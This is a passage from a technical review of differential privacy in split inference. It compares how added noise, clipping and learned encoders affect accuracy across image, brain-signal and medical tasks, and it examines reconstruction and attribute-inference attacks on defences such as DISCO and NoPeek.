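At stricter settings, the losses were larger and depended more on the split point. The table shows the losses for house numbers and traffic signs.

| Dataset and split point | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, layer 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| House numbers, layer 2 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| House numbers, layer 3 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
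| Traffic signs, layer 1 | 9.9% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs, layer 2 | 28.3% | 9.9% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Traffic signs, layer 3 | 74.4% | 28.1% | 5.2% | 3.5% |

At ε = 5, moving the split point from the first position to the third raised the loss on traffic signs from 9.9% to 74.4%, a larger difference than any between datasets at ε = 200. A designer who tested only one split point might therefore misjudge how well accuracy on traffic signs holds up under noise.

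The accuracy gap between applications also depends on ε. At ε = 10, the system read house numbers with more than 89% accuracy at every split point. On CIFAR-10, it was almost useless until ε reached about 50. Comparisons of accuracy loss between applications therefore need to state ε and the split point.

### Two studies of brain signals

The results of two 2026 studies of electrical brain recordings seem to conflict on how much noise reduces accuracy. Gomasta and colleagues found that noise hardly affected their system's ability to tell rest from mental arithmetic. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani found that noise left a network unable to detect epilepsy.

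Sadiq and Toorani summarised each patient's recordings in 363 numbers, clipped this vector to length 2 and added noise. Without noise, the network had a balanced accuracy of 0.675. With Gaussian noise at ε = 10, it labelled every patient epileptic, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the same as guessing. With Laplace noise, balanced accuracy was 0.342.

The two results differ mostly because the studies added different amounts of noise. Gomasta and colleagues' strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, on features scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Sadiq and Toorani's Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2. A vector of 363 numbers with a Euclidean length of 2 has a typical entry of about 0.1, so their noise was about 19 times as large as the signal. Relative to the signal, that is about 60 times Gomasta and colleagues' strongest noise. The two results therefore can't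 show that detecting epilepsy is more sensitive to noise than detecting mental arithmetic.

Sadiq and Toorani's results are also very imprecise. They had only 17 patients, five of them with epilepsy, and drew the noise once for each setting. Even without noise, the network's ordinary accuracy was 12 out of 17, which a program could match by always answering "no epilepsy". The Laplace noise was less than a third as strong as the Gaussian noise but gave a worse result, which suggests chance played a large part. As they acknowledge, the Laplace noise was also far too weak for a formal privacy guarantee at ε = 10. Its scale was 0.4, and the guarantee would need about 7.6.

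Gomasta and colleagues compared noise with masking, which replaces the most revealing features with their average values, and with NeuroPriv, their learned encoder. They divided the data differently when testing the encoder, so the table shows how much each method changed balanced accuracy from its own starting point. For the private traits, a larger fall means better protection.

| Protection | Task | Gender | Age group | Identity |
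|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | −0.006 | −0.058 | +0.093 | −0.124 |
| Masking 8 of the 17 features | 0.000 | −0.027 | +0.041 | −0.200 |
| Learned encoder | −0.007 | −0.295 | −0.322 | −0.486 |

All three methods kept almost all of the task accuracy, but the encoder reduced the attackers' success on every private trait much more than noise or masking did.

The results for age need caution. Independent noise can't add information about a person's age, so the apparent rise of 0.093 must reflect chance or a weakness in the attackers. Before any protection, the best attacker scored 0.789 on age in the encoder's test but 0.322 in the noise and masking tests, slightly below guessing, so those tests had very little information about age for noise to remove.

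Dividing the data differently also changed task accuracy by 18 points before any protection, far more than any of the three methods did.

### Learned protection on medical images

Learned protection can also help one application and harm another. In *DiffusedSplitFed*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) trained a split network to outline structures in medical images. Five simulated clinics kept the first and last layers, and a server ran the middle ones. To protect the features, small trained networks at the split points disturbed them with noise and then partly restored them. The restoring step learned to keep the information needed for outlining.

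Shiranthika and Saeedi tested three versions. Version 1 mixes in both information from the correct outlines and an average feature computed from separate reference images. Version 2 uses only the average feature, and version 3 uses neither. For comparison, they also clipped the features to length 1 and added plain Gaussian noise.

Accuracy here is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The figures below are averages over ten runs with protection only on the forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction.

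| Protection | Skin lesions | Embryos | Fetal ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| Learned, version 1 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 0.887 |
| Learned, version 2 | 0.892 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Learned, version 3 | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.886 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.005 | 0.763 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.662 | 0.570 | 0.752 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.637 | 0.252 | 0.663 |

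All three learned versions improved the outlines of skin lesions. Versions 1 and 2 made the outlines of embryos worse, while version 3 slightly improved them. These differences were statistically significant, but the benefit for skin lesions depended on how the images were divided among the clinics. In the main test, one clinic had 6,325 skin images and another had nine. When Shiranthika and Saeedi divided the images evenly and trained for longer, the unprotected system scored 0.896 and no learned version did better.

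Plain noise produced larger differences between the three tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the score fell by 0.22 for fetal ultrasound and by 0.64 for embryos. At the lowest noise level, the score fell most for skin lesions, but at the higher levels in the table it fell most for embryos.

The effect of the clipping bound also varied between applications. With noise of 0.3, doubling the bound from 1 to 2 raised the score for skin lesions from 0.358 to 0.667. With noise of 0.02, the same change lowered the score for embryos from 0.736 to 0.517. A larger bound preserves more of the feature's size, so it should normally help when the noise is fixed. The embryo result shows that a setting can be hard to carry over from one application to another.

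Shiranthika and Saeedi did not calculate a privacy budget for the noise, so these scores can't be matched to a value of ε.

### Repeated runs

Noise can also make a system's average accuracy vary more between runs. For Shiranthika and Saeedi's system on skin lesions, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.005 without protection to 0.061 with noise of 0.3 and a clipping bound of 1.

Even when average accuracy barely changes between runs, the answers for particular people can change a lot. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues studied this in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) by training models repeatedly on the same data, with new random noise each time. They added the noise during training to protect the training records, not to the feature a user sends.

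They measured disagreement for each person with the formula

4p(1 − p),

where p is the share of trained models that answer "yes". The value is 0 if every model gives the same answer and 1 if the models split evenly.

Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 models to classify tumours from clinical measurements. At ε = 2.5, most correctly classified a 56-year-old patient's tumour as malignant. At ε = 0.5, 58% did and 42% classified it as benign, so the random numbers drawn in training largely determined the diagnosis.

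In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 50 networks trained at each of several settings, average accuracy at ε ≈ 2.2 was 65.4%, with a standard deviation between networks of only 0.3 percentage points. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would miss how much the networks disagreed on some images. When the ten-class task was treated as ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a cat, average disagreement was only 0.11, but its 95th percentile was 0.81, a level at which about 28% of the networks gave the less common answer.

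Results on small datasets also varied widely between models. Kulynych and colleagues trained models on 489 records of credit application decisions and measured how often each model ranked an approved application above a rejected one. At ε = 0.5, the average was 52%, close to guessing, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between models.

They also derived a formula for a simple classifier that answers "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. If x is the input, θ holds the weights and training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, then

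p = Φ(θᵀx / (‖x‖σ)).

Here θᵀx is the weighted sum before noise, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For an input of length 1 with a sum of 1, 84% of models output "yes" when σ = 1, but only 60% do when σ = 4. Inputs with a sum near zero get inconsistent outputs even with little noise.

The same reasoning applies when a phone adds noise to its feature z before a classifier of this kind processes it. The probability of a "yes" is then Φ(θᵀz / (‖θ‖σ)), so clear cases usually get the same answer and borderline ones may not. Unlike noise in training, which is fixed once the model is finished, the phone's noise changes with every query, so the same photograph can get a different answer the second time. Taking the majority answer over repeated queries would be more reliable, but each query uses more of the privacy budget.

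### Whether encoders are steadier

There is good evidence that noise reduces accuracy much more in some applications than in others. Ryu and colleagues found the same order of datasets at three split points, and Shiranthika and Saeedi found large differences between three medical tasks at the same noise level. The size of the difference depends heavily on the privacy budget, the clipping bound and the split point. The range of 12.8% to 96.7% adds little to this evidence because the methods and noise levels vary as well as the applications.

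The accuracy lost with learned encoders also varies. *LightSplit* (2026), a study of split training, found that a learned compression layer reduced accuracy by 0.5% to 3.8% on pictures of clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the loss reached 16.9% when the layer compressed the features 32-fold. This range is about as wide as the one Ryu and colleagues found for noise at ε = 200, but the tests differ too much to compare directly.

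Shiranthika and Saeedi's study comes closest to a fair test because it ran learned protection and noise on the same three tasks, ten times each. With protection on the forward pass, scores ranged from 0.849 to 0.903 for the learned versions and from 0.228 to 0.870 for noise. This supports the view that learned protection can give steadier accuracy. However, the study ran reconstruction attacks on the unprotected features and the learned versions but not on the noisy features, so it is unclear which noise level, if any, gives the same protection as the learned versions.

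## Why the same noise costs some applications more than others

Noise changes a prediction when it pushes a feature across the boundary between one class and another. An application therefore loses little accuracy if the distance between its classes is large relative to the noise. Accuracy on clean features does not reliably indicate that distance, so losses under noise are hard to predict.

### The distance between classes

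Suppose a server has to tell photographs of tea from photographs of coffee, and both are equally common. The average feature for tea lies a distance m from the average feature for coffee. Individual photographs scatter around their class average with standard deviation s in every direction, and the phone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The scatter and the noise are independent, so their variances add to s² + σ², and if the scatter is also Gaussian, so is the total.

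The server does best by choosing the nearer average. It makes a mistake when scatter and noise together carry a feature more than halfway towards the wrong average, so its accuracy is

Φ(m / (2√(s² + σ²))),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With s = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Distance between classes, m | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with σ = 1 |
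|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 60% |

Without noise, the three tasks look equally easy. A distance of 0.5 between classes is already five times the scatter within a class, so a network trained on clean features gains almost nothing by moving the classes further apart, which helps only when noise is added.

Ryu and colleagues report results that closely match this example. With the network split after its third layer and no privacy protection, their system read 92.95% of house numbers and 92.87% of traffic signs correctly. At ε = 5 it lost 4.6% of its accuracy on house numbers and 74.4% on traffic signs. A task with lower accuracy on clean features can also lose less of it to noise. Without noise, the system did better on CIFAR-10 (81.7%, averaged over the three split points) than on STL-10 (68.1%). At ε = 10 it kept about 84% of its accuracy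 on STL-10 but was almost useless on CIFAR-10.

### The number of classes

Local differential privacy also sets a ceiling on accuracy that depends only on ε and the number of classes. Suppose there are K equally likely classes, and let pₖ be the probability that the server answers k when k is correct. The definition of local differential privacy then forces the server to answer k with probability at least pₖ/e^ε when any other class is correct. Every class therefore attracts some wrong answers from each of the other K − 1 classes. If a is the average accuracy, the average error must satisfy

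1 − a ≥ (K − 1) · a/e^ε,

which rearranges to

a ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1).

| Number of classes | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 5 | Ceiling at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

A system can't reach 90% accuracy unless the privacy budget ε is at least 2.2 for two classes, 4.4 for ten and 9.1 for 1,000. Beyond ten classes, each tenfold increase in the number of classes adds about 2.3 to the required ε. So a budget large enough for a yes-or-no question can be too small for useful accuracy on a task with many possible answers, whatever encoder the designer uses.

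A simple method called randomised response reaches the ceiling. The device releases the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise releases one of the other values at random (*Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, 2014). *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) uses the same method to estimate how common each value is in a population. *Locally Private Sampling with Public Data* (2024) proves that it is optimal for private sampling when all values are equally likely.

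The method's drawback for split inference is that the device must run the whole network to compute the class before randomising it. A device that runs only part of the network has to randomise a feature instead, which can reduce accuracy far more.

A calculation shows how much more. Suppose the device clips features to length 1, and the encoder is so good that every photograph of a class produces exactly the same feature. Suppose also that the K class features are all equally far from one another, at the greatest distance that clipping allows, √(2K/(K − 1)). By Balle and Wang's exact condition, Gaussian noise with σ = 1.0 gives ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001. A server that chooses the nearest class would then have the following accuracy:

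| Number of classes | Ceiling at ε = 10 | Gaussian noise on perfectly separated features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 2% |

Adding classes beyond the first ten barely changes the distance between any two classes, but with more wrong classes, it is more likely that noise will make one of them look nearest. Real features give lower accuracy than these ideal ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ha and colleagues, accuracy at ε = 10 was 14% with the Gaussian mechanism and 58% with their reshaped version of PrivUnit2, so the choice of mechanism explains part of the gap between real and ideal features.

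Experiments on the ImageNet photographs also suggest that noise lowers accuracy more when there are many classes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, multiplied the features inside every block of a vision transformer by random numbers between 0 and 2. This noise, which has no ε, lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 72.9% with 1,000 classes, but only from 89.2% to 88.0% with 100. The number of classes wasn't the only difference, though, because they fine-tuned an existing network for the 1,000 classes and trained a new one from scratch for the 100.

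### Early and late split points

The split point affects accuracy because it determines how much noise a feature needs and how well that feature separates the classes. Maeng and colleagues tested this by setting the noise at each split point to meet the same Fisher-information bound on reconstruction error, 1/dFIL = 10. They compared an ordinary network with plain noise added to an encoder trained to compress the feature and tolerate the noise.

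| Task and split point | Accuracy without protection | Plain noise | Encoder trained for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early | 92.7% | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 92.7% | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, late | 92.7% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment analysis, early | 91.0% | 50.8% | 82.8% |
| Sentiment analysis, middle | 91.0% | 76.6% | 83.0% |
| Sentiment analysis, late | 91.0% | 90.3% | 83.0% |

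On CIFAR-10, plain noise made an early split useless and left a late one fairly accurate. An early layer passes on nearly every small change in the picture, including changes unrelated to the picture's class. An attacker can use all of these changes, so meeting the bound takes a lot of noise. Later layers respond less to irrelevant changes and separate the classes better. In the two-class model, this means a smaller σ for the same m.

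The trained encoder gave much of the benefit of a late split without requiring one. At the middle split point, it raised accuracy from 22.1% to 91.4%, a bigger gain than moving the split from early to late gave under plain noise. It also helped a film recommender, which Maeng and colleagues scored by how often it ranked a film the user liked above one they didn't. Plain noise lowered the score from 0.823 to 0.746 at the same bound, and the trained encoder raised it to 0.825.

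Sentiment analysis, which classifies sentences as positive or negative, was an exception. With a late split, plain noise lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the trained encoder lowered it by eight. The encoder's accuracy was about 83% at every split point, and stayed between 81.9% and 82.8% when Maeng and colleagues made the privacy target ten times stricter. Since the amount of noise hardly mattered, most of the eight-point loss probably came from changes to the encoder, such as the compression. At the stricter target, accuracy with plain noise at the late split also fell to 82.7%, about the same as with the trained encoder. Training an encoder for noise is worthwhile only when plain noise would reduce accuracy more than the training does.

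The same value of 1/dFIL may also mean different levels of protection for the two tasks, because an error of a given size means something different for pixels than for the vectors that represent words. Maeng and colleagues advise choosing acceptable values separately for such applications.

### Why two studies recommend opposite splits

Ryu and colleagues found that differential privacy works better when the device runs fewer layers, which looks like the opposite conclusion about split points.

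The studies disagree because they keep different things constant. Ryu and colleagues add Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε to each entry of the feature, where B is the clipping bound for that split point. For a given ε, the noise scale is therefore the same fraction of the bound at every split. Splitting early then helps because the server can retrain more layers to handle the noise and can average it out over more partly redundant numbers. The first layer of their network outputs 98,304 numbers, and the next two output 65,536 each.

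The extra entries also weaken the privacy guarantee. Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning* that if the noise on each entry stays constant, the total privacy budget has to grow with the number of entries. Ryu and colleagues' early split can therefore have a weaker total guarantee than a later split with the same stated ε. Maeng and colleagues add more noise to features that reveal more, which removes the early split's advantage.

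A designer who sets the noise so that photographs are equally hard to reconstruct at every split point can expect a later split to keep more accuracy. Ryu and colleagues' advice applies when the ratio of noise to clipping bound is fixed, and even then it has exceptions. On STL-10 at ε = 10, the accuracy losses for splits after one, two and three layers were 7.0%, 25.6% and 14.5%.

### Variation within a class

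Ryu and colleagues suspect that noise reduces accuracy more when the members of a class look very different from one another. As a rough guide, they suggest that more specific classes vary less. For example, German shepherds look more alike than dogs in general. They judged the variation in their four datasets by eye and ranked them, from least to most varied, as house numbers, traffic signs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10. The main accuracy losses they report follow the same order. They leave a formal proof to future work.

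Four datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when nobody has measured the variation. The pictures illustrating the ranking show aeroplanes for STL-10 and birds for CIFAR-10, and birds may well vary more than aeroplanes in any collection. Other differences could also affect the losses. The training sets ranged from 10,000 pictures for STL-10 to 73,200 for house numbers, and Ryu and colleagues chose a separate learning rate and training length for each dataset.

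In the simplest form of the two-class model, by contrast, noise lowers accuracy less when the classes are more spread out. With m = 2, noise of σ = 1 lowers accuracy from nearly 100% to 84% when the scatter s is 0.1, and from 84% to 76% when s is 1. The loss is 16 percentage points in the first case and only eight in the second, because noise adds proportionally less to features that already vary a lot.

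Clipping can reverse this result, because variation within a class uses up part of the length that clipping allows. Suppose a feature has 100 entries, and the averages of the two classes are opposite points at distance 1 from zero. If each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, the class average contributes 1 to the feature's squared length, and the variation adds another 100 × 0.1² = 1 on average. Scaling such features down to length 1 reduces the distance between the class averages from 2 to about 1.4.

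If the scatter is 0.2 instead, it contributes 4 to the squared length, and scaling leaves a distance of only about 0.9. Without noise, accuracy is almost perfect on both tasks. With σ = 1, it falls to about 76% for the more compact classes and 67% for the more varied ones. This makes Ryu and colleagues' conjecture plausible, but the relevant variation in this model is what remains in the feature after the device's layers have processed the picture. Two dogs can look very different without lowering accuracy if the encoder gives them similar features.

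### Losses that remain when the noise is nearly gone

CIFAR-10 is a poor test of the conjecture because some loss remained at ε = 5,000, and the other datasets also lost some accuracy for reasons other than noise. The table shows Ryu and colleagues' losses, averaged over the three split points, as a share of accuracy without differential privacy.

| Dataset | Loss at ε = 10 | Loss at ε = 200 | Loss at ε = 1,000 |
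|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 13.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| STL-10 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | almost useless | 13.5% | 12.7% |

Raising ε from 200 to 1,000 cuts the noise to a fifth but reduced the accuracy loss by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Most of the gap between CIFAR-10 and the other datasets at ε = 200 therefore comes from something other than noise.

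The datasets differ in how well they tolerate noise, but the evidence comes from the smaller budgets. The system began to work at about ε = 5 for house numbers, ε = 10 for traffic signs and STL-10, and ε = 50 for CIFAR-10. As ε fell from 1,000 to 10, the accuracy loss grew by 11 percentage points on traffic signs and by 10 on STL-10. By that measure, traffic signs tolerate noise no better than STL-10, although Ryu and colleagues rank them as less varied.

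Clipping is one possible cause of the remaining loss. Ryu and colleagues' system, like ARDEN, scales down roughly half of all features. Scaling keeps the proportions between a feature's entries but removes differences in overall size, which the server's layers may have used to recognise objects. The retraining is another possible cause, because only the server's layers could adapt. A run with clipping and no noise would help separate these causes, but Ryu and colleagues don't report one.

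Clipping doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the device's layers can adapt to it. When Maeng and colleagues built a differentially private encoder for comparison with their own method, they retrained it with clipping in place so that accuracy without noise would not fall. The fixed device layers in Ryu and colleagues' system are therefore plausibly part of the problem. The layers' earlier training on CIFAR-100 is a less likely explanation, because that dataset is much like CIFAR-10.

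The best clipping bound also depends on the application and the privacy budget. Ha and colleagues tested bounds set at different percentiles of feature size in public data. On CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, the 10th percentile, which scales down about 90% of features, consistently gave better accuracy than looser bounds. On handwritten digits, the 30th percentile was best. These tests used budgets of at most ε = 10, where tightening the bound greatly reduces the noise. At ε = 5,000 there is hardly any noise to reduce, so a tight bound only distorts the features.

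### Noise on the numbers that matter

Some entries of a feature may separate the classes well while others contribute almost nothing, a difference that the feature's overall distance between classes does not show. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the useful entries as those that vary little within a class and a lot between classes. Equal noise on every entry reduces accuracy mainly by disturbing these useful entries, so an application can lose a lot of accuracy even though most of its feature is irrelevant to the task.

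*CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, 2026) applies this idea to hospitals that want to share what their models have learned about outlining structures in medical images. Three models, each trained on a different private collection, process the same set of non-private images. A trusted party averages their features and adds Gaussian noise once to protect the patients in the three private collections. Another hospital then trains its own model to match the noisy averages.

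A feature here consists of many channels, each the output of one filter. Butt and colleagues measure a channel's importance, s꜀, by how strongly small changes in it affect the task error, using the average squared gradient. They then choose the noise σ꜀ for each channel to minimise

Σ s꜀ · σ꜀²

without exceeding a fixed privacy budget. When all channels have the same sensitivity, the solution makes σ꜀ proportional to 1/s꜀^(1/4). A channel that is 16 times as important as another gets half as much noise. If the feature had only those two channels, this choice would reduce the weighted damage by 26% compared with equal noise. If all channels were equally important, it would bring no benefit.

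Butt and colleagues measured success with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Images | Equal noise, ε = 1 | Equal noise, ε = 8 | CANAL, ε = 1 | CANAL, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 82.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| Polyps in the colon | 69.4% | 73.7% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 59.8% | 66.2% | 61.4% | 67.0% |

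With equal noise across applications, tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered the score by 1.2 points for skin lesions, 4.3 for polyps and 6.4 for breast ultrasound. These differences are useful evidence that the effect varies by application, because the procedure and the formal budget were the same for all three. CANAL improved the score at every budget tested, but only by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the large differences between applications remained. The receiving hospital's model also learns from the hospital's own labelled images, so the scores probably understate how much accuracy a server would lose if it had only the noisy features.

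### Well-separated features in private training

Theory about private training supports the idea that noise does less harm when classes are well separated. The results don't carry over directly to noise on a user's query, because private training protects the training records. But the geometry is similar, because in both cases the classifier has to tell the classes apart despite random errors.

*Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from ARDEN's designers) aims to explain why pretrained networks help so much. It cites a result by De and colleagues in which privately training only the last layer of a pretrained network reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. An earlier private network trained from scratch reached 67.0%.

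Their explanation uses neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed late in the training of classifiers. The features of each class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. This is the ideal arrangement in the calculation for Gaussian noise above. Wang and colleagues measure how far a real feature is from its ideal point by β, the largest difference in any single entry. For two classes, they show that the part of the error due to privacy noise is at most

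exp(−n²ρ / (2(1 + β²p)²)),

where n is the number of training examples, p is the number of entries in the feature, and ρ is the budget in zero-concentrated differential privacy. If β is no larger than 1/√p, then β²p is at most 1, and making the feature longer hardly affects the bound. If β is larger, the number of examples needed grows with β²p.

On CIFAR-10, the typical β was about 0.10 for a pretrained vision transformer and 0.20 for ResNet-50, an older image network. The transformer produces features of 768 numbers. At that length, the bound would require about 3.7 times as many examples with β = 0.20 as with β = 0.10, which agrees with the transformer's better results under private training. However, a β of 0.10 meets the condition only for features of up to 100 numbers, so even for the transformer, the theory doesn't guarantee that length has no effect.

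Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) examines the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. On CIFAR-10, the margin was zero for both the transformer's features and ResNet-50's, because some examples lay on the wrong side of the boundary. With a few of these outliers removed, the transformer's features had the larger margin. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) proves for a small network that private training needs a stronger signal, relative to the random variation in the data, than ordinary training. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses between groups to gradient clipping, unequal amounts of data, and differences in how strong each group's features are.

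Wang and colleagues also tested adding noise to the features at inference, which is closer to split inference. They trained a classifier privately on the transformer's features and then added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to the test features. They varied the feature length by dropping entries or adding copies. The privately trained classifier became much less accurate as the feature grew longer, while an ordinary classifier was mostly unaffected. A service that protects its training records with noise may therefore lose more accuracy than an ordinary one when users add noise to their queries.

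Shortening the feature reduced the problem. In a further test with noise on both training and test features, Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the features varied most. Keeping ten directions, matching the number of classes, worked best. Keeping 100 didn't help, probably because the other 90 contained mostly noise. Wang and colleagues found the directions from the private data without adding noise to that step, so a real system would have to use some of its privacy budget on it or find the directions from public data.

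## Whether the protection holds against an attacker who adapts

If a noise system is accurate only at budgets as large as ε = 200, the evidence that it protects anyone is that attacks on its features have failed, as it is for most learned encoders. Noise systems that are accurate enough to use often rely on such tests, even though supporters of noise criticise encoders for doing so.

A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, because a better attacker may succeed. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* raises this objection to all privacy scores based on attacks. The scores depend heavily on the attacker's abilities and give only a lower bound on leakage. If an attacker identifies a quarter of the users, the features contain at least enough information to identify that many.

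### What a fair test needs

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In split inference, such an attacker knows the device's layers, trains new networks on the defended features, and has a good model of what inputs usually look like. In experiments, each of these makes a large difference to how well the attack works.

Qiu and colleagues reconstructed faces from an early split more accurately when they knew the layers' parameters (structural similarity of 0.945) than when they could only query the layers (0.591). The attacker must also train a new attack model, because in Noorbakhsh and colleagues' tests on text, a new model recovered far more words than the one used to train the defence.

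An attacker can reconstruct inputs more accurately with a good model of what they look like. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to attack large vision transformers. With a split after the last layer of a network called CLIP, their reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.67 to the originals. Similarity fell to 0.40 when they replaced the generator with one trained only on pictures of bedrooms. The 2019 search by He and colleagues, which assumes little more than that pictures are smooth, scored 0.39. A defence that withstands the 2019 search may therefore fail against an attacker with a general image generator.

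### Guided diffusion against two learned defences

Lei and colleagues tested their attack on DISCO and NoPeek, two defences that had protected features better than others in an earlier comparison. DISCO trains a small network on the device to discard the channels that most help an attacker rebuild the picture. NoPeek lowers the distance correlation between pictures and features. Lei and colleagues applied each defence at three strengths to two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. At the strongest settings, DISCO discarded half of the channels and NoPeek's privacy term had a weight of 5.

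The table shows the results at those settings, with the split after the last of the 12 layers. Accuracy is for sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The first similarity score is the structural similarity index, computed at several scales. The second compares the features that a separate pretrained network computes from the two pictures, so it comes closer to comparing their content.

| Network and defence | Accuracy | Structural similarity | Similarity of content |
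|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 79.9% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| CLIP, DISCO | 78.0% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| CLIP, NoPeek | 77.9% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2, no defence | 83.8% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2, DISCO | 82.9% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2, NoPeek | 83.2% | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Both defences made the reconstructions from CLIP worse, but much of the content survived. On DINOv2, DISCO gave almost no protection.

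The DISCO figures are for an attack that Lei and colleagues had adapted to the defence. Their original attack failed on CLIP with DISCO at full strength, reaching a structural similarity of only 0.08. Accounting for the discarded channels raised this to 0.46, so testing only the original attack would have made DISCO look successful.

These results come from ten pictures in each of three collections, so small differences between the scores mean little. Lei and colleagues added the defences by fine-tuning existing networks, whereas NoPeek's designers trained theirs from scratch, so a network trained with NoPeek from the beginning might resist attacks better.

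A simpler defence weakened the attack more. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and a classifier often doesn't need to know the patches' order. Shuffling the patches on the device made the reconstructions worse, even after Lei and colleagues trained a network to guess the original positions, which it did correctly for 21% of patches. Some reconstructions still showed key features of the originals, so shuffling isn't dependable, and it doesn't suit tasks where position matters.

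### The GAN attack

Qiu and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, to attack ResNet-18 at an early split, using small photographs of faces. The structural similarity was 0.945 without a defence, 0.922 with DISCO, 0.929 with Siamese (another defence based on learned features) and 0.785 with NoPeek. They conclude that DISCO and Siamese are weak against current attacks and that NoPeek is still somewhat effective.

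The comparison is uneven. DISCO discarded only 10% of channels, its weakest setting in Lei and colleagues' tests, while NoPeek had a weight of 5, its strongest setting in those tests. Qiu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the defended networks, so NoPeek's better protection may have come with a greater loss of accuracy. They also list a defence that adds Laplace noise, but give no result for it.

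### Hiding one trait at a time

An encoder can hide the trait its designer chose and still reveal others, as Samragh and colleagues found with gender and makeup. Stadler and colleagues tested this more widely on LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs, using 12 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling, heavy makeup and pale skin. For each attribute, they trained a network to predict it, then trained attackers to infer the other attributes from the network's last layer.

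To compare the task with the attacks, they measured how much the features improve a guess:

gain = log₂(accuracy with the features / accuracy without them).

For the network's own task, "without them" means always giving the most common answer. For an attacker, it means guessing from the correct task label alone, since the server is supposed to learn that label.

With ordinary training, every task had at least one other attribute for which the attacker's gain was larger than the network's gain on the task. Features for detecting a smile improved guesses about whether a person was white, and features for detecting an oval face revealed a lot about gender.

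Stadler and colleagues then retrained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but for every task they could still find another for which the attacker's gain exceeded the task's. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect, because leakage of one attribute rose as they suppressed another. With a second technique for hiding attributes, the attacker's gain exceeded the task's for two of the four attributes they tested.

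The gain measure makes some leaks look larger than others. If 80% of people share the most common answer to the task, a network that is right 90% of the time has a gain of 0.17. An attacker who improves from 50% to 60% accuracy on an evenly divided trait has a gain of 0.26, although many people would consider that a modest leak. Some of the attributes, such as "attractive", are also matters of opinion. Stadler and colleagues chose them partly because their mathematical argument for such a trade-off assumes uncertain labels.

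Even so, the finding undermines a common kind of evidence for encoders. PAN tested whether attackers could identify drivers, and NeuroPriv tested three traits that its encoder had learned to hide. Neither test could detect whether the encoder leaked more of any other information. A fair test of a learned encoder should include traits not used in its training.

### Noise on small pictures

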